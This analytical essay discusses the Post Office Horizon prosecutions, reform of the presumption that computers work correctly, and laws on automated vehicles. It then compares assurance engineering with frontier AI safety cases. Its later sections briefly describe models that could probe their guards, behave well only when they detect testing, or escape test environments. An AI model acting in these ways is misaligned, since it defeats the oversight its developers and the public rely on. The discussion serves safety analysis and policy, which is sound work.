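The Post Office prosecutions showed that this trust was misplaced. From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of postmasters and employees for theft and fraud because its Horizon computer system showed shortfalls in their branch accounts. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022), a briefing Thomas co-wrote, states that the accused could not see the bugs and had no means of rebutting the presumption. Fujitsu, which was responsible for Horizon, kept a log of known errors. A judge used such records to conclude that software errors could have caused the shortfalls, but only in December 2019, after a group of postmasters had sued.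 Courts had quashed more than 70 convictions by June 2022, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

Bohm and colleagues blamed the presumption for widespread injustice. The Post Office's conduct was another cause. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. The two causes reinforced each other because the presumption required defendants to produce evidence, and the Post Office did not disclose the evidence they needed.

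Thomas, Ladkin and their colleagues did not want section 69 back. They thought it practically impossible to prove that every operation of a system as complex as Horizon was correct. Such a proof requires formal methods, which the industry mostly did not use, and the attempt might fail even with them. They wrote that a law could require these methods for critical systems, but that law would have to come first. So Thomas accepted weaker evidence for an accounting system than the proof he wants for railway signalling software.

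They proposed that courts presume all software is fallible and then ask how likely it is that an error affected the particular evidence. A bug can easily produce one wrong number in a spreadsheet, but it is unlikely to produce a long, coherent chain of emails. Courts should also consider the system's record of errors and whether it meets the standards for its purpose. The Law Commission had relied on a scholar's remark that most computer errors are immediately obvious or caused by wrong data. As a counterexample, the paper described a trial of nurses accused of falsifying patient records in 2012, which collapsed three years later when a technician working for the system's manufacturer admitted the cause of the discrepancies.

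The 2022 briefing turned the idea into a two-stage procedure. If someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds, the party relying on it must first disclose its records of known bugs, its audits, the standards it followed, and evidence that it controlled changes to the system. If these records are poor, or show many bugs or a relevant one, the court moves to a detailed examination. Bohm and colleagues argued that the disclosure would not be onerous, because any well-managed system already has such documents.

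The scheme suits a learned system less well, because a company can log a neural network's known mistakes but often cannot trace a mistake to a fault and show that it has corrected that fault. The 2020 paper mentions AI only in passing, listing errors in training data as one possible cause of wrong computer evidence.

### The stalled reform

The UK government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The legal scholar Stephen Mason thanked Thomas and Ladkin in his response, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), where he argued that computer scientists do not accept a presumption that all software is reliable.

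On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that her amendment would have let a court admit disputed computer evidence only if it was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable, or if nobody could reasonably challenge it. After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the postmasters, believed she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot said this left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable, and Baroness Kidron called the planned change a "quick fix". The bill had become law by May. It is unclear whether new rules have followed.

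The government objected in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could hold up prosecutors. Experience in France and Germany weakens this objection. According to Arbuthnot, the minister's own letter to him said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Criminal justice had not come to a stop in either country.

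### New laws on driverless cars and defective products

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the approval process that Kemp found missing in Britain. Before a company can put a self-driving car on the road, it must satisfy the transport secretary that the car can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and conditions. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, as Thomas's principle requires. The Act sets no confidence level like his 99%. But its benchmark, a "careful and competent" human driver, is stricter than the average driver he suggested, because the average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers.

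The company must also give regulators the safety information they require, and it commits a crime if it misleads them or withholds that information. Government inspectors can investigate incidents. The company owes these duties to the authorities, so an injured person would normally have to use the ordinary court disclosure rules to see the safety evidence. Most victims should not need that evidence, because under an earlier Act of 2018 the insurer pays if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was negligent.

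The 2024 Act also deals with part of Thomas's worry about drivers. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how it drives until the car has signalled for them to take over and the time allowed has run out. This rule still depends on an assumption Thomas questioned, that a bored passenger can become a competent driver in that time. Drivers whose cars only assist them do not get this protection. In June 2025 the government expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

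The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does not bind Britain, but it goes further in helping victims. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, though not that anyone was negligent. So the burden starts with the victim, contrary to Thomas's principle, but several rules can shift it:

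- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product is so complex that the victim still faces excessive difficulty, it is enough to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

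If a similar rule had applied to the Post Office, its failure to disclose Horizon's errors would have counted against it. The directive also stops companies from excluding this liability by contract, which answers Ladkin's doubt for the harms the directive covers. A manufacturer is still liable if the defect arrived later, in an update it controlled. But it generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of neural networks may well try to use this defence. Thomas would presumably see the inability to discover such defects as a reason not to deploy the system.

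### The cost of waiting for evidence

Strict duties may delay cars that would save lives, which is the harm Kalra and Paddock warned of. Thomas's lecture cited estimates that human error causes 75% to 95% of road accidents. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of British driving and halve the deaths on it, each year spent gathering evidence would mean about 87 more deaths, based on the 2015 total of 1,730 road deaths.

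The best reply is that this calculation takes it as given that the cars are safer, which is what the evidence is supposed to establish. If the cars instead doubled the death rate, a year's delay would save about 173 lives. On these invented figures, delay leads to more deaths on average only if the chance that the cars are safer is above two-thirds. If a regulator is already 90% sure that they are safer, waiting to be 99% sure would lead to about 61 more deaths a year on average.

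So the objection is strong against a very high threshold, but much weaker against making the company produce the evidence. If the company does not have to show which kind of car it has built, other road users find out by being exposed to it. A regulator can reduce the harm done by waiting if it allows a small service first and expands it as the evidence improves. This fits RAND's call, which Thomas quoted, for regulations that evolve with the technology. Rules on preserving accident data and compensating victims need not delay a launch.

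## How his view compares with AI safety research

Many AI safety researchers worry about systems that, unlike railway signalling software, have no fixed purpose, and that might become more capable than people and stop obeying them. Thomas discussed that possibility in his June 2017 lecture on artificial intelligence without reaching a conclusion.

### Superintelligence

In the lecture, Thomas described the "singularity", the point at which machines design ever more intelligent machines and far surpass human intelligence. He quoted a 2014 newspaper article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that no physical law prevents machines from outperforming human brains, and that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They criticized the world for preparing for AI roughly as if aliens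 had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had only promised to leave the lights on.

Thomas then cited Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, who thought machines more intelligent than people were very far off because progress towards general common-sense reasoning had been so slow. Thomas concluded that it was not yet clear whether AI would bring extraordinary progress or whether the warnings would come true and this would be "our final century".

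Bundy's reason is much weaker now. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Thomas has made no known public statement on superintelligence since 2017.

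On 2 September 2023 Thomas recommended an article to the System Safety mailing list, sending a link under the subject line *Useful article on AI and safety by John McDermid* (2023). The National Preparedness Commission had published the article that July, with a title that described its subject as the "principles and pragmatics" of AI safety. McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, led the research programme that produced AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. Thomas added no comment, so his recommendation does not show which of McDermid's views he shares.

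### Different harms and different evidence

The British government defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Thomas's work on driverless cars easily fits this definition. But Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, written for the House of Commons Library, that people in the field disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Thomas has not compared his approach with research on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so the comparisons here are inferences from his principles.

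Thomas is mainly concerned with systems that fail at their assigned task, such as a car that does not brake for a pedestrian. Frontier AI researchers also fear models that deceive their testers, escape their developers' control, or help a user build a weapon. In the weapon example, the software does what the user asked, so checking it against a specification based on the user's wishes would not reveal the problem.

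Thomas's statistical tests estimate how often a system fails in representative use, while frontier AI testers often look for the worst behaviour they can provoke. Such testing can reveal a danger that ordinary use would almost never trigger, but it gives no failure rate, and a tester who finds nothing may not have tried the right approach.

They also differ on whether anyone can judge safety without a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which presents AMLAS, insists that safety claims make sense only for a particular system, role and environment. For many harms this is clearly right. A language model's mistake about a drug dose is harmless in a novel but may be fatal in a hospital. However, a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus is a hazard in almost any product. For such a hazard,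 the developer can make a safety claim about the model itself, provided the developer assumes the most dangerous plausible user instead of a typical one. A hospital using the model would still need its own safety case.

### Guards around a component nobody understands

The main point of dispute is whether engineers can assure a learned system at all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, come closest to Thomas's standard. They say the most critical systems must typically fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing cannot show this, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at the system's behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and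 its inner workings are opaque.

They therefore assume that the learned component will make mistakes and surround it with simpler systems that check it while it runs. The chance of harm on each use is then

*P*(harm) = *P*(AI errs) × *P*(guard misses the error, given that the AI errs)

Suppose the AI errs once in 100 uses and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those errors. Harm then occurs once in a million uses. Modest testing can support the first number. If the guard is a small conventional program, engineers can support the second with proof and further tests. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this arrangement to how engineers already use bought-in software of uncertain origin inside critical systems.

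Such a guard is the kind of small, simple component that Thomas's National Research Council committee preferred. In his AI lecture, Thomas also quoted Turing's 1947 remark that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The remark is a good reason to put a guard around an intelligent component, though Thomas did not apply it to safety engineering.

However, some guards need machine learning to detect the danger, as with the person on the railway line. If fog causes errors in both a driverless car's main network and its guard's, the guard might miss half of the main network's errors instead of one in 10,000, and harm would occur once in 200 uses. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of guard in several layers and restricting each to narrowly defined conditions. They still list the assurance of AI-based perception as a research topic, so their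 method reduces this problem but does not solve it.

### A safety case for a stop-sign detector

The York researchers try to build a safety case for the learned component itself. Their method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages, which Paterson and colleagues work through for an imaginary stop-sign detector in a driverless car.

Engineers first set the scope by deciding what the detector must do for the car to be safe. They might start from how many stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss. In the example, the detector must recognise a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres. It may report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

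The second stage turns these requirements into measures that machine learning developers can use. The detector must score at least 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into one number. It must reach this score across set levels of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The levels in the example make 1,728 combinations, though not all of them could occur.

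In the third stage the engineers examine the data, which take the place of a detailed specification. The pictures must be relevant, accurately labelled, balanced across the kinds of sign, and complete enough to cover the conditions. The example pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. Too few pictures show heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones.

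Developers then train many candidate networks, record the reason for each decision and choose the network with the best trade-off between missed and false signs. Verification, the fifth stage, must be independent of the developers and use pictures they have not seen, with a deliberately high share of difficult cases. It can include some formal proof. In the example, a tool called DeepCert calculates how much simulated fog it takes to make the network misclassify any of the test pictures. Such a proof covers only variations on those pictures, and the techniques cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses. The last stage checks that the detector still meets its requirements once it is installed in the car.

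This is much better evidence than a single accuracy score, and outsiders can review it. But in the example, much still depends on the rest of the car. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% means a phantom stop sign roughly every three seconds, so the car must wait for several detections before it brakes. If it waited for five in a row, and errors in different frames were unrelated, the chance of five false detections in any run of five frames would be one in ten billion. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the real chance is probably higher.

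Missed signs raise the same issue. If engineers measured the 95% as an average over all signs, a detector could pass by recognising nineteen signs perfectly and never detecting the twentieth. They would need to measure detection per encounter with a sign as well as per frame.

AMLAS conflicts less with Bloomfield and Rushby's approach than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both have merit, and think the choice depends on how much credit to give the learned component. AMLAS can justify modest claims about such a component, but guards are necessary when the system has to be far more reliable than those claims can support. Thomas would probably agree, since he defended statistical testing for modest targets and rejected it for very high ones.

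### AI in nuclear plants

The dispute has practical consequences for critical infrastructure. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, examines the use of AI in nuclear operations. Possible uses include predicting when equipment needs maintenance, helping operators when something goes wrong, and sending robots into areas too dangerous for people.

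British nuclear policy requires the developers of a computer-based system to show excellent practice from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors to examine the result thoroughly. Adelard found that machine learning undermines both kinds of justification. Good practice for machine learning is still unsettled, and following it would remove faults less reliably than in conventional software, because engineers cannot trace what they intended into the trained network. Assessors can do little more than test the network, and good results on two similar inputs do not guarantee a good result on an input between them. Retraining the network to correct one error may introduce others.

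Adelard concluded that in many cases no amount of testing was likely to give as much confidence as engineers expect of conventional software. It mostly limited its analysis to networks whose training ends before use, because it thought it would usually be infeasible to show that every later change was safe. Ladkin made the same distinction for aircraft controls in 2018. Adelard's agreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is not fully independent support for their view, since Bloomfield co-founded the firm.

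Adelard did not conclude that nuclear sites should avoid AI. It advised engineers to analyse the whole system before the AI component and to look for ways to tolerate the component's errors. For example, a face recognition system at a gate can be set to favour refusing entry, because staff can usually correct a wrongful refusal. Many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where people may be able to check the AI's output before anyone relies on it. Adelard warned that a human supervisor is a safeguard only if they can recognise an error and intervene successfully. Otherwise the supervisor may become a "liability sink", much like Koopman's moral crumple zone.

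### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from these older industries. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen proposed that developers use one to argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They described four arguments a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI systems acting as advisers judge it to be safe. The fourth was meant for when AI had become much more powerful.

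Thomas has not commented on the proposal, but an assurance engineer who shared his principles would object to each argument. Evidence that a model is unable to do harm comes largely from testers' failed attempts to make it do so. If users later find better prompts or connect the model to new tools, as they may, that evidence no longer applies to the system in use.

The argument from control is the closest to Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, and the most promising for that reason. But a railway interlock does not have to stop a component that is trying to get past it. If a model can look for weaknesses in its guard, the guard's record against accidental errors may be weak evidence of how it would perform against deliberate ones. A developer that uses a second AI model as the guard also has to show that the two models do not miss the same problems.

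Developers base their case that a model is trustworthy on how it behaves when they watch it. Thomas's rule for statistical testing was that a system must receive the same mix of inputs in the test as in use. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test, so even a million good results would not rule out bad behaviour afterwards. An AI adviser's judgement is useful evidence only if somebody has shown by other means that the adviser is reliable, since otherwise the developer is relying on a second unverified system.

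The York group's 2025 BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") addresses a different weakness, the lack of a stated use. It applies to both narrow AI and frontier models, and includes the new hazards of a powerful model in a safety case for the whole system in its setting. It also covers trade-offs between safety and other ethical concerns, such as privacy. Such a case is closer to Thomas's standard than one for the model alone. But the company that trains a general-purpose model often does not know where its customers will use it, so someone has to decide which parts of the case the developer must supply and which the customer must supply.

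In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) described current practice, in which a company may publish a safety case before it releases a model, invite outside auditors to examine the claims, and then publish the results. But outsiders cannot confirm that the auditors tested the same system that customers use, or that the published test record is complete. An assurance engineer would see this as a basic failure of configuration control, the practice of recording exactly which version of a system each piece of evidence describes. It also falls short of the "independently verifiable evidence" that Thomas required in his May 2017 lecture on correct software.

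Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, might one day supply the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby find missing. It has not done so yet, and in March 2026 Adelard still described the decision-making of current AI systems as opaque.

A more modest aim would be to build monitors that read some of a model's internal activity while it runs. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, these would be guards. They could detect a problem that does not show in the model's answers, which would be an advantage over testing from the outside. But an engineer would still have to measure how often they miss such problems, and could not treat their readings as proof that the model is safe.

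### What Parliament has asked for

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. These include no evidence of safety before release, no independent verification of developers' claims, and no power to stop a deployment. Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models, so it has no guarantee of access before release or of any action when it disagrees with a company's own assessment. The committee made recommendations on each gap and suggested that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm may be needed.

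The committee's findings fit Thomas's principle well, though it did not present them as an application of his ideas. Thomas demands that those who create a risk control it and show that they have done so. The duty to prevent harm corresponds to the first demand, and evidence before release corresponds to the second. Another of the ten gaps is that harms and acceptable levels of risk are undefined. Without these definitions, a developer cannot make the explicit claim that the National Research Council committee wanted, and an independent verifier has no agreed standard to check a claim against.

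The committee also addressed dangers that hardly arise with cars. It wanted stronger controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models, because AI agents had already broken out of test environments. Safety evidence provided at release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them as a carmaker recalls a faulty car. Thomas's principle implies that such releases should require the strongest evidence.

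In 2017, Thomas expected most countries to lack the power to regulate AI fairly on their own in a competitive world economy, and few politicians to have the foresight or courage to try. The committee also faced the problem of limited national power, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. It asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

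Burnham took up part of this on 30 November, when he proposed four principles for international discussion: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Independent experts would check whether developers were managing the risks, and might work inside the companies. Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Experts inside a company would see more than outsiders, but their findings would be of limited use to the public if the company controlled what they published.

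Burnham's principle of transparency would require developers to disclose what they know about the risks and to report incidents quickly. A company that had barely studied its model could comply by admitting how little it knew. Thomas's principle would require the company to find out what the risks were before exposing anyone to them.
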